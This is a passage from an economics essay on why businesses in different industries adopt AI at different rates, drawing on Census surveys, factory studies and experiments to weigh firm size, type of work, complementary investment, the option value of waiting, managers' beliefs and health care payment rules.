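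AI models help less with physical work. A model can't inspect a weld or count bricks until someone installs cameras, which are a fixed cost at every site. Mistakes on a production line tend to cost more than mistakes in a draft email, which a worker can correct before sending. Production is therefore more likely to need the last gains in accuracy, which are expensive.

### Splitting the gap

These pieces allow a rough division of the gap between two industries into firm size, type of work and whatever is left over.

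Firm size explains little of the gap in adoption between industries. Willison's figures for autumn 2026 imply that about 32% of firms with 50 or more workers use AI, compared with about 23% of smaller ones. If one firm in ten had 50 or more workers in one industry and one in a hundred did in the other, size alone would make their adoption rates differ by 0.09 × 9, or about 0.8 points. The effect is small because each firm counts once and most firms in every industry are small.

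If adoption were proportional to the exposure score, type of work alone would put retail's adoption rate at 33.9% × 0.289 / 0.584 = 16.8%, 17 points below finance's 33.9%. It would put manufacturing's at 33% × 0.454 / 0.548 = 27%, 6 points below professional services' 33%. Manufacturers tend to be larger than professional firms, so size should narrow that gap.

| Percentage points | Finance over retail, May 2026 | Professional services over manufacturing, late 2025 |
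|---|---|---|
| Firm size | 1 | −1 |
| Type of work | 17 | 6 |
| Unexplained | 2 | 16 |
| Total gap | 20 | 21 |

Retail and manufacturing have almost equal gaps in AI use, but the type of work accounts for nearly all of retail's gap and less than a third of manufacturing's. Assuming that use rises more than proportionally with the score would attribute more of manufacturing's gap to its work, but would also predict far less AI use in retail than there is. No rule in which use rises with the score can explain why manufacturing, which scores higher, uses no more AI than retail.

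Manufacturing's score may be too high, because job advertisements probably over-represent engineers, planners and managers, and factories may find many machine operators in other ways. But for the type of work to explain the whole gap, the true score would have to be about 0.2, below that of hotels and restaurants, which is hard to believe of an industry with so many designers, buyers and schedulers. The unexplained 16 points could include the cost of reorganising a factory, inertia, or predictive AI that managers don't think of as AI. The calculation can't separate these factors.

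Firm size matters more when each worker, rather than each firm, counts once. If 70% of one industry's workers and 30% of another's are in firms with 250 or more staff, and the rest are in firms with fewer than 50, Willison's rates imply a difference in AI use of about 7 points. Even so, AI use also differs between large firms in different industries. Among firms with 250 or more workers, 77% in the information sector used AI, compared with 42% in finance, according to an analysis of July 2026 Census data by WeWork, the office rental company, reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. The rate was 63% for finance firms with 100 to 249 workers, which suggests that figures for such small groups are noisy. Yu and colleagues' finding that technology companies in the S&P 500 are far ahead of the rest is firmer evidence, since every company in that index is large.

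### Construction

Construction seems to be the clearest case of an industry with little for AI to do. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that 1.4% of construction firms used AI to produce goods or services between September 2023 and February 2024, the lowest rate of any sector alongside agriculture. Information had the highest, at 18.1%. Weighting firms by number of workers raised construction's rate only to 1.9%, so large contractors can't have been far ahead of small ones.

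Construction's exposure score of 0.397 is higher than that of wholesale trade, health care or retail. If AI use were proportional to exposure, about 13% of construction firms would have been using it when 18% of information firms were. The score is probably misleading, because it is based on job advertisements. Contractors advertise for estimators and project managers but often find bricklayers through people they know, so the advertisements describe work that few people in the industry do.

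One-off projects are another obstacle. Suppose progress-tracking cameras cost $15,000 to install and configure at each site and save $1,000 a month in inspections. They pay for themselves after 15 months. On a house that takes eight months to build, the contractor would lose $7,000 and is right to refuse them. A factory that installs the same cameras over a line it runs for ten years, with the same monthly saving, gains $105,000.

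None of this applies to the builder's office, where bids, schedules and invoices recur on every job. Recent trade surveys suggest that AI is spreading there. Jones Walker, an American law firm, surveyed 125 construction executives, and Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) reports that all their companies were using, piloting or exploring AI. The uses it covers include desk work such as scheduling and quantity takeoffs (working out from the drawings how much material a job needs). In Britain, Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) reports that 57% of firms in a trade survey for the first half of 2026 had increased their use of AI from a year earlier, and 22% weren't using it at all.

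Neither survey gives an adoption rate comparable to the Census rate. "Exploring" can mean that someone once tried a chatbot, and a firm that answers a law firm's questionnaire about AI is probably more interested in AI than a typical firm. The surveys are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

### "Not applicable"

The Census Bureau asks firms that don't plan to use AI in the next six months why not, and lets them choose several reasons. In the 2026 supplement, 61.6% chose "not applicable", according to WeWork's analysis. About 56% of all businesses had no plans to use AI, so roughly a third of American businesses consider it irrelevant to them. North Carolina's results closely track the national ones. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that 63% there chose "not applicable", about 22% chose lack of knowledge, about 22% chose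 privacy or security concerns, and only 7% chose cost.

JBizNews' *U.S. Census Bureau Finds Only 18% of American Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) gives a much higher "not applicable" rate, nearly 82%, for firms with fewer than five workers. That number is doubtful. Firms of that size are roughly six in ten American employers. If they are also six in ten of the firms answering this question, the rate among larger firms would have to be only 31% to produce the overall rate of about 62% (0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 31% ≈ 61.6%). Such a large gap is implausible when the two groups use AI at such similar rates. The 82% is also suspiciously close to the 80.9% that the 2023–24 supplement found for firms of all sizes. "Not applicable" is almost certainly the most common answer among the smallest firms, but 62% is a safer estimate of how many give it.

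These answers suggest that lagging firms have little use for AI, but they may overstate this. A manager can tick "not applicable" after working out that AI wouldn't pay, or without ever having considered it. Bonney and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that some firms that knew little about AI may have chosen this answer. In the version of the questionnaire on omb.report, a site that archives federal forms, "not applicable" was the first answer and lack of knowledge the fourth, which made this easy to do.

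The answers also shifted quickly between the two supplements. "Not applicable" fell by 19 points, while lack of knowledge rose from 7.3% nationally to about 22% in North Carolina. The work of barbers and dry cleaners hardly changed in those two years, but the tools improved, and the Bureau's broader wording gave firms more reason to see AI as relevant. The fall therefore shows that firms' answers can change even when their work doesn't, but it can't show how many firms had never looked into AI.

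Other surveys get different answers because their questions are different. ICIC, an American non-profit that supports businesses in poorer urban areas, found that almost three-quarters of small business owners who don't use AI said the reason was that they didn't know enough about new digital tools. In the British government's *AI Adoption Research*, the most common reasons were limited skills and the lack of an "identified need", which could apply both to businesses that had looked for a use for AI and to those that hadn't.

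*Mapping AI into Production* gives more direct evidence, from an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Researchers gave some of them information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, mostly in product development and strategy. The startups had presumably been looking for uses already, so a plumbing firm that has never looked may be missing more. But it may also have fewer to find, since most of the new uses were in functions that a plumbing firm barely has.

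Firms also misjudge AI's usefulness in industries where it is common. In late 2025, finance and professional services firms underestimated how much AI use in their sectors would grow by the following spring, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis study that TechInformed describes. If these firms misjudged the next six months, a dry cleaner's answer that AI is "not applicable" is weak evidence of how useful it will be to the business over the next few years.

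A business that correctly answers that AI is "not applicable" may later find it worthwhile if learning to use it takes less time. Take a barber who spends two hours a week, or 100 hours a year, on paperwork. With the general assistant in the earlier example, the time saved is worth $900 a year after running costs, but learning to use it costs $2,000, so the barber is right to ignore it. If a friend or supplier cuts the learning time from 50 hours to 10, the cost falls to $400 and the barber gains $500 a year.

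## What must a firm change before AI pays?

A barber who wants AI to help with paperwork needs only a subscription and some time to learn. A factory that wants AI to predict which machine will fail next must also change its records, its software and the way its mechanics work. Economists use the term complementary investment for the spending on data, skills, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays. An industry that needs a lot of this investment can lag even where AI suits its work, and a firm that starts late under pressure from a rival still has to make the same changes.

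### Five changes in one factory

Take a bottling plant that loses $400,000 a year to pump breakdowns. It buys software that can predict half of them, so the most it can save is $200,000 a year. To save anything, it has to make five changes:

1. It needs usable records. The software learns from past failures, so someone must have logged which pump failed, when, and what its pressure and temperature were beforehand. A notebook full of entries like "fixed pump" is no help.
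2. It needs connected systems. The pressure readings may sit in the machine's controller, the repair history in a maintenance program and the stock of spare parts in the accounts software.
3. It needs trained staff. Mechanics must learn what a warning means and how often the software raises a false alarm.
4. It needs to redesign the work. If mechanics still service every pump every three months, the warnings only add jobs. The savings come from servicing the pumps that need it and ordering parts when a warning arrives.
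5. It needs someone with authority to change all this. Stopping a line that still runs costs the shift manager output today, while the maintenance department gets the benefit next month. Somebody above both has to decide.

Each change is worth little without the others. If the shift manager ignores the warnings, the plant saves nothing, even if its records are good. A trial that includes the first three changes but not the last two can therefore make a useful system look ineffective.

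*Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) reviews evidence that American firms adopting AI most often report retraining staff, developing new workflows, buying cloud and storage services, and overhauling how they manage data.

### The electric motor

The usual historical example is the electrification of factories, which Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little by then.

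Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. The shafts turned even if only one machine was working. Machines were arranged along the shafts regardless of the order the work required, and factories had several floors to keep the shafts short.

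Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts. They saved some power, but the work went on as before. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then have one floor and a lighter structure, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a fault in one place no longer stopped everything else. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David credited electrification with roughly half of the acceleration.

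Factory owners had known about electric motors for decades but waited, mainly because their old buildings still worked and replacing them to get a better layout did not pay. The threshold account applies here too, with the cost of rebuilding added to the price of the motor. The delay was therefore longest where firms had the most invested in the old way of working. AI rarely requires a new building, so the comparison is more useful for explaining why gains come late than for predicting how many years they will take.

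### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also distorts the figures people use to judge whether a technology works. Suppose a firm gets AI for free and has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of output a year. It moves some of them to cleaning up records, training colleagues and redesigning the work. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Workers building capabilities | Output per remaining worker | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker, all 100 |
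|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100,000 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | 15 | $100,000 | $8.5 million | $85,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $105,000 | $9.45 million | $94,500 |
| 3 | 5 | $115,000 | $10.93 million | $109,250 |
| 4 | 5 | $120,000 | $11.4 million | $114,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 15%, then recovers and ends 14% above where it began, tracing a J over time. Part of the fall is an accounting effect. In year 1 the firm pays 15 people to build something valuable, but its accounts record only their wages. Adding the $1.5 million they would otherwise have produced brings output back to $100,000 per worker. In year 4 the accounts overstate productivity, because they show more output from the same staff and equipment but leave out the capabilities that made it possible. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out this explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), with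 evidence on software and research spending at American public companies.

The firm gives up $2.05 million of output in the first two years and gains about $2.33 million in the next two, so it is slightly ahead after four. If it has to earn 10% a year on its money, it is still about $170,000 behind then and breaks even only in the fifth year. A firm that can't borrow, or expects to close or sell the business before then, has good reason not to start.

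A dip can also be a real loss that better accounting would not remove. Staff make mistakes with a new system, and the firm may run the old process alongside it as a backup. An AI system that tunes a production line by trying different settings will spoil some output while it learns.

### What happened in American factories

The most detailed evidence on the dip comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a compulsory 2021 survey, conducted with the Census Bureau, that 68% of the plants answered. The survey covers about 28,500 plants averaging about 170 workers, and the researchers weighted the adoption figures to represent all of the country's roughly 300,000 plants. Its questions to managers covered AI in six functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and specific technologies, such as machine vision.

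On this measure, 22.8% of plants used some AI in 2021, and AI covered about 8% of production. Yet the Census Bureau's other survey found that only about 12% of manufacturing firms used AI in late 2025. The plant figure is probably higher partly because managers who are asked about particular uses remember the AI inside equipment and software they already have. It also counts a firm with several plants more than once. Even so, the high figure makes it more likely that unreported predictive AI accounts for part of manufacturing's unexplained gap.

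The data predate generative AI, which reached most firms only after late 2022. They describe predictive AI and AI-guided machines.

McElheran and colleagues estimated AI's early effect on productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and equipment, in three ways. They combined the survey answers into an index of AI use and measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in that index, which is a typical difference between two plants.

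| Comparison | Productivity loss per standard deviation of AI use |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 with similar size, industry, management, skills and equipment | 1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 (about 55,000 firms) | about 2% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having AI expertise | about 44% |

The result of the first comparison depends on what the researchers hold constant. Plants that used more AI had about 10% more output, largely because they were bigger. They had no significant advantage over plants of the same size in the same industry. The 1.3% loss appeared only when the researchers also accounted for the plants' equipment. The second comparison is more convincing because it compares each firm with its own past, which rules out lasting differences between firms as an explanation. But it assumes that practically no firm used AI in 2012.

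The 44% loss needs more caution. A plain comparison can mislead if well-run plants are quicker to adopt AI, so the researchers looked for something that affected productivity only through AI use. They chose whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it scored about 0.08 of a standard deviation higher on the AI index and had about 6% lower output per worker. If AI caused all of that 6%, a rise of one full standard deviation in the index would lower output per worker by about twelve times as much, on a logarithmic scale. Accounting for equipment as well brings the loss to 44%, with a margin of error from roughly 13% to 65%.

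Any other difference between the two groups of plants is also multiplied by twelve. McElheran and colleagues checked for such differences in workshops that make small custom batches and in firms with a single plant, where expertise made no difference to AI use. They found no significant productivity gap in either, as they had hoped, but neither check was precise enough to rule out a gap of 6%.

The 44% applies to the roughly 3% of plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise, and the researchers do not present it as typical. These plants were much less likely than average to have highly digitised operations or to share a site with the firm's headquarters. In the bottling plant example, they had the trained staff but may have lacked the records and someone nearby with authority.

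Some of the damage seems to have been real disruption. AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people in the short run, and missing entries in the accounts would not cause half-finished goods to pile up. These results rely on the same comparison as the 44%, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

### Old plants and young firms

Age made the biggest difference. By the same method, plants more than 25 years old lost roughly two-thirds of their productivity per standard deviation of AI use, while younger plants had no significant loss. The comparison of firms with their own past also points to age, without relying on managers' answers about expertise. Its coefficients imply that the early effect was positive for firms younger than about 13 years and negative for older ones.

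The likely reason resembles David's. Old plants get much of their productivity from routines their staff have refined over decades, such as reviewing performance figures with line workers and making sure everyone knows the day's targets. McElheran and colleagues found that old plants dropped such practices as they took up AI, and calculated that this accounts for about half of the productivity they lost. Line workers had used these reviews to report problems, and the new systems apparently did not replace what the workers knew.

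Firms that put more emphasis on finding new markets also lost less productivity when they used AI. Between 2012 and 2017, firms with an average emphasis lost about 2.5% per standard deviation of AI use, while those one standard deviation above average lost about 1%. Competing on low cost did not reduce the loss. Plants that ran a few products continuously, which gives an AI system steady data to learn from, seemed to lose less. In firms with several plants, the plants without AI became more productive when others in the firm adopted it, so a large firm can recover some of a plant's losses elsewhere.

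The evidence for the upward part of the J is weaker. Among firms that survived from 2017 to 2021, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 points more growth in employment, 0.5 in sales and 0.3 in sales per worker over the four years. Young firms gained the most, and the advantage in sales per worker falls to zero at a firm age of about 46 years.

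A gain of 0.3 points recovers little of an early loss of about 2%, although the two figures measure productivity differently. The sample also leaves out firms that adopted AI and then closed, so its average overstates how well adopters did. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when, or whether, the typical adopter's gains exceeded its losses.

### What adopters have in common

If the need for complementary investment holds firms back, firms that have already invested should adopt AI more often. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (2026), Calvino, Costa and Haerle tested this on official surveys from 15 countries, including Canada, Japan, Korea and much of western Europe. National experts ran the same code on each country's confidential data. The data come from various years between 2017 and 2023, so they cover little use of generative AI.

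Firms with 250 or more workers were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms of similar age in the same industry that had 10 to 19 workers. The gap ranged from 5 to 37 points across countries. Firms that used more digital technologies other than AI were more likely to use AI in all nine countries with the necessary data. Employing computing specialists was associated with AI use in five of six countries, but training other staff in computing was associated with it in only two of five.

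Firms also tended to add AI to other systems they already used. The technologies most often used alongside others were cloud computing, fast broadband and two kinds of business software, one that links orders, stock and accounts and one that stores customer records. These provide much of the first two items on the bottling plant's list.

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) separates kinds of AI more finely, using Danish data. It links 2023 and 2024 surveys of firms with at least five workers to government records on each firm and its employees. About 31% of firms used "core AI", meaning machine learning, language processing, machine vision or voice recognition. Another 23% didn't know whether they used it, and the researchers counted them as non-users. Half of the firms in the 2024 survey used generative AI.

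Larger firms were more likely to adopt every kind of technology the researchers studied. A firm with 10% more workers was about half a percentage point more likely to use core AI, and a firm with twice as many workers was about 3.5 points more likely. Digital records were more strongly associated with adoption. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on how much of their information they stored digitally, across six functions, were 8 to 10 points more likely to use core AI. Firms that relied on cloud services were more likely to use core and generative AI, but no more likely to use robots, automated storage and similar equipment.

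The workforce skills linked to AI use differed by type of AI. Firms with more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely to use core AI, though this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the shares of women and immigrants in the workforce. Firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI and, to a lesser extent, core AI. Firms with many technically trained workers who had no degree were less likely to use either, which is a bad sign for industries that rely on skilled trades.

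Firms also seem to need different resources to start using AI than to expand its use. Among firms that already used core AI, size, digital records and higher wages predicted how many technologies they had, but reliance on the cloud did not. Higher wages may indicate a more capable workforce.

### Do records and skills cause adoption?

None of this proves that better records or more graduates would make a given firm adopt AI. Pulito and colleagues used 2022 figures for firms' size and staff, so AI use reported in the 2023 or 2024 surveys is unlikely to have affected those figures unless the firm adopted AI earlier. But they measured digital records and cloud use, which were among the strongest predictors, at the same time as AI use. A firm may tidy up its records because it wants to use AI, and many cloud services come with AI built in.

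Some evidence suggests that AI adoption does not simply reflect well-run firms being quicker to do everything, including digitising records, hiring graduates and trying AI. If it did, more productive firms should have been more likely to adopt AI. But in Denmark, output per worker did not predict adoption among otherwise similar firms, and McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict AI use. They consider organisational readiness a key barrier.

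In the OECD comparison, AI users were more productive than other firms, by 7.7% in France and 31% in Belgium, but in eight of ten countries the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Calvino and colleagues controlled for skills and other digital technology. One reading is that AI added little by itself before 2023, and that the investment around it raised productivity. The comparison doesn't establish whether AI benefits firms more when they have made that investment, as the complementary-investment explanation predicts. Finding out would take an experiment that gave randomly chosen firms help with their records and training, then compared AI's effect on them with its effect on the rest.

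### Is a chatbot any different?

"AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. That fits the factories she studied, but an assistant that drafts letters comes much closer to plug-and-play because it works from whatever the user types and needs no sensors or repair history. Firms may therefore need to change a lot to benefit from AI in factories but almost nothing to benefit from it in offices.

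Adoption rates give this argument some support. Generative AI reached half of Danish firms within two years of ChatGPT's release, well ahead of core AI technologies that had been on sale for much longer. Pulito and colleagues attribute the difference to lower barriers, and note that the figure may include employees who use public tools on their own. Factories also seem more concerned about cost. In the 2021 survey, 43% of American plant managers named cost as a barrier to AI, the most common answer. Among North Carolina businesses of every kind, only 7% of those without plans to use AI named it. The two surveys worded the question differently, but we would expect a gap that large if set-up costs weigh mainly on factories.

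However, generative AI has spread in a familiar pattern. In Denmark, it was more common in firms with digital records and cloud services, and its use was more strongly linked to firm size than the use of core AI was. Czarnitzki and colleagues found that in Germany it was more common in larger and younger firms with many graduates and active research. Calvino and colleagues expect productivity gains from generative AI to keep depending on skills and digital systems, no matter how easy the tools are to use.

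These patterns don't necessarily mean that generative AI is hard to set up. Graduates write more than fitters do, so a chatbot has more to do from the first day in a firm full of graduates. How much set-up is needed depends more on the job than on the type of AI. An assistant can draft a polite reply to a customer with no preparation. To tell a customer where an order is, it needs access to accurate order records, and the firm must decide what the assistant may promise. The second job saves far more labour, but it requires most of the set-up on the bottling plant's list.

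Complementary investment is therefore a good explanation of why adopters use AI in so few functions, and why production is one of the least common. But it does little to explain why about 88% of American manufacturers reported no AI use in late 2025, when one person drafting emails with a chatbot would have counted. A factory's sales office writes quotations much as a consultancy does, and it can use an AI assistant to write them without connecting any machines.

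## Is slow adoption inertia, caution or the effect of rules?

A factory whose sales staff write every quotation by hand may be missing easy savings. It may also be right to wait, perhaps because its software supplier will add an AI feature next year. Or a defence customer may forbid it to put drawings into outside software. The Census survey would count the factory as a non-user in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the factory is making a mistake, it has to notice it. If it is right to wait, it needs the better software to arrive. If a secrecy rule stands in the way, only the customer can change it.

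Inertia means failing to adopt AI when it would be profitable, because of habit, internal resistance or mistaken beliefs. A firm without AI is inert only if the gain from adopting it would exceed the full cost, including records, training and reorganisation. Adopting now must also be worth more than adopting later, and the rules must allow it.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a system costs 100, which the firm can't recover, and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 60 to the firm, with equal chance. The firm can buy it now, or wait a year, find out which, and buy only if the system is worth 180. At a discount rate of 10%, which makes 110 next year worth 100 today, the two choices compare like this:

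- Buying now: 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20
- Waiting: 0.5 × (180 − 100) / 1.1 = about 36

The firm should delay the project even though it is profitable. The difference of about 16 is the option value of waiting, which arises because a firm that waits avoids losing 40 if the system turns out to be worth only 60. Although the system is worth 120 on average, the price would have to fall to 70 before buying at once was as good as waiting.

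*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a classic example of the same reasoning. A factory costs $800 to build and earns $100 in its first year, then either $150 or $50 every year after that. Building now is worth $300, while waiting a year is worth $386, even though the firm gives up the first year's income.

The value of waiting depends on how uncertain the result is. In this table, the system always costs 100 and is worth 120 on average.

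| Possible values | Buying now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 130 or 110 | 20 | 18 |
| 180 or 60 | 20 | 36 |
| 200 or 40 | 20 | 45 |

Waiting also has to cost the firm little. The firm in the example should buy now if an extra year's use of the system is worth more than about 16. Pindyck notes that some firms can't wait, for instance when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. Waiting also makes sense only if the purchase is hard to reverse. Uncertainty is a poor reason for never having tried a chatbot, because a firm can cancel the subscription after a month, but it is a much better reason for not rebuilding a production line around this year's software.

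A plant that waits will see whether next year's models are better, but it won't learn whether its own repair records are good enough until it tries to use them. If the firm learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 20 / 1.1, or about 18. A trial that costs 10 and shows whether the system is worth 180 or 60 is worth about 26, more than either buying now or waiting.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), written from a venture capital firm, models a firm that can install AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The pilot builds skills the firm can use later, and it is better than waiting only if the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost. In the model, faster progress in AI can also be a reason to delay, because a system installed today may capture only part of later improvements. For example, if the full system would make the firm 20% more capable, and a firm that waited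 would have a 90% chance of wanting to adopt next year, faster progress favours waiting unless the installed system can capture at least 75% of that progress. A firm that can easily swap one AI model for another is more likely to reach 75%.

Tewari's model leaves out competitors and limits on borrowing, so it can't show how many firms are right to wait. There is little evidence on that question. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. They attribute this to the option value of waiting. But a firm might also invest less because it expects AI to reduce demand for what it sells, and the investment figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

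### Old systems and wary staff

Companies often blame their existing software for slow adoption. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, lists older and proprietary systems among the barriers that earlier researchers had found. A firm can have good or bad reasons for keeping an old system. Suppose a warehouse spent $500,000 on stock-control software three years ago. Rejecting an AI system because of that spending would be a mistake, since the money is gone either way. But if the old software still does most of the job, and the new system would cost $150,000 to save $20,000 a year, a manager would be right to reject it.

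An outsider would struggle to tell these two managers apart. McElheran and colleagues found that old plants bore most of the early losses, so the manager of an old plant that holds off may have judged its prospects correctly, even if the decision looks like inertia and the manager would explain it as "we've always done it this way".

People inside an organisation may use the word inertia for something closer to caution. In the interviews for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), eight participants described inertia that slowed AI adoption despite growing interest. They attributed it to uneven technical skills, memories of failed digital projects and approval procedures much slower than AI development. The delay also helped the organisations manage risk. Because they have a social mission, they may have more to lose from a public mistake than a wholesaler does.

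Internal resistance is easier to identify when researchers know that a technology is profitable. David Atkin and colleagues offered football makers in Pakistan a cheap new cutting tool that wasted less material, but few adopted it. The workers who cut the material were paid a fixed sum per piece, so they earned less while the tool slowed them down, and they misled the owners about its value. When the researchers offered workers a bonus worth about a month's pay for showing that they could use the tool, more firms adopted it. The tool hadn't changed, so its value to the firm can't have been the obstacle. No comparable experiment has tested whether workers resist AI for this reason, but the same conflict could arise in any firm where a new technology saves the owner money at the workers' expense.

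### What managers do when their beliefs change

Middle managers could block AI even when senior executives want it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, a working paper from the Melbourne Institute, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about AI changes managers' plans for using it. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 managers from an online panel, half in the United States and half in Britain, and showed each manager one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another covered its potential to replace workers, and the third, for comparison, gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said how likely they were to expand or reduce AI use in their teams, whether they would argue for it in their organisation, and how many staff they expected to have in a year.

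Managers who saw the video about job losses scored 0.4 standard deviations lower than the comparison group on plans to adopt AI, and the gap was slightly larger on willingness to argue for it. About two in three scored below the comparison group's average, when about half would have if the video had no effect. Their staffing plans also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, though they were no less willing to argue for hiring. The video on productivity had no significant effect on average, but it raised support for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams rarely used it.

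Internal resistance, with managers protecting their staff from a tool that would benefit the firm, is an unlikely explanation because the managers also planned to have fewer staff. Merritt and colleagues found that about 40% of the fall in adoption plans was associated with lower ratings of AI's benefits and another 30% with higher ratings of its risks, which looks more like caution. But the video contained nothing about the managers' own firms, so it didn't change the value of AI there. If two minutes of general information can change a manager's plans that much, those plans probably didn't rest on a careful estimate of what AI would save.

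Merritt and colleagues measured managers' intentions right after the video and did not check what they did later. Their sample is also a poor match for the lagging industries. About three-quarters of the managers said their teams used AI at least a few times a week, and people on online panels tend to be comfortable with technology. The managers most relevant to a builder or wholesaler are the few with little experience of AI, and they were the ones whom good news about productivity could sway.

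The second experiment tested mistaken beliefs more directly. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed more than 80,000 addresses from the official register and received 1,736 usable responses. The respondents resembled the profession fairly well in age, sex and region, and most worked in small firms, with a median of nine employees.

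Each adviser estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could already do. The researchers then showed randomly chosen groups of advisers how their estimates compared with those of the German employment agency's research institute. A control group saw only its own estimates.

| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Advisers who guessed lower |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
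| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

The figure for clerks proves little, because nobody can guess higher than 100%, and even an adviser who answered 95% would count as underestimating. The figures for advisers and auditors are better evidence, but the institute estimates what is technically possible, not what would be profitable, and it gives every core task equal weight. Some advisers said that clients want personal explanations, and that some hand over the year's receipts in a box for someone to sort. Advisers who gave low figures may have been thinking of clients like these.

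Seeing the institute's figures for all four occupations raised the advisers' own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Brüll and colleagues then calculated how an average change in beliefs affected the firms' plans:

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 points |
| Plans further staff training | 76% | about +5 points |
| Expected change in profit | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
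| Expected change in wages | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | no significant effect |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | no significant effect |
| Posted a job advertisement, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | no significant effect |

Some of these firms had evidently underrated AI, and correcting them made them keener to adopt it. This counts as inertia caused by mistaken beliefs if AI would in fact be profitable for them. The experiment can't establish that, because the higher profits were only the firms' expectations. It also didn't track whether the firms adopted AI. The closest measure of behaviour was whether advisers who had never heard of AI tools for tax work asked for a link and clicked on it. About 81% did so without the information, and receiving it raised that share by only 2.4 percentage points.

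Most firms in the control group already planned to adopt AI, but more than two-thirds of those with up to three employees never used generative AI at the time. Mistaken beliefs can't be the main obstacle for a firm that wants AI but doesn't yet have it. Such a firm may lack the time to choose a tool, or it may be waiting for a better one.

### Rules in health care

Health care, the usual example of an industry that rules slow down, has an AI adoption rate of about the national average, so rules can't be keeping AI out of the sector as a whole. They affect some tools much more than others.

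In the United States, software that looks for disease in scans generally counts as a medical device, so hospitals cannot adopt it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, allows its maker to sell it. Once it is on sale, a hospital has to settle who pays if the software misses a tumour. A doctor may be sued for trusting the software when it was wrong, or for overruling it when it was right, and the hospital will want to know whether its insurance covers either case.

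Payment can be a greater obstacle to adoption than regulatory approval. American insurers pay for much outpatient care by the procedure, according to billing codes, and a clinic may earn nothing extra for using a tool that has no code. Suppose the software costs $25 a scan, saves $10 of a doctor's time and saves the insurer $60 in later treatment by catching disease early. The tool creates a net $45 of value per scan, but the clinic loses $15. If a new code pays the clinic $30, the clinic gains $15 and the insurer is still $30 better off.

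A clinic that refuses an AI tool before a billing code for it exists is responding to payment rules, rather than showing inertia or caution. The tool would lose it money, and it would learn nothing by waiting. This delay can last years. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first system to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image, but a billing code for that kind of test didn't take effect until 2021.

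Administrative tools avoid most of this. A 2016 law excluded software for running a clinic, such as scheduling and billing programs, from the definition of a medical device. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, have spread through American clinics within a few years. The doctor checks the draft before signing it, so a mistake is usually easy to correct, and the clinic benefits from the time saved without needing a new billing code. Privacy law still applies, and the clinic needs a contract on how the supplier will handle patients' records, but that is a smaller hurdle than a regulator's review.

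Health care's adoption rate counts office tools and diagnostic tools together. Much of its recent growth probably comes from office work, and AI in diagnosis could be well behind. Rules don't explain every gap within the sector. Nursing homes lag far behind doctors' offices, although both handle patients' records under the same privacy law. Nursing home staff spend more of their time washing, feeding and moving people, and AI does little to help with that work.

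Regulatory approval can also speed adoption. A hospital that can't judge a scan-reading tool for itself has good reason to wait, and a regulator's review removes some of the doubt.

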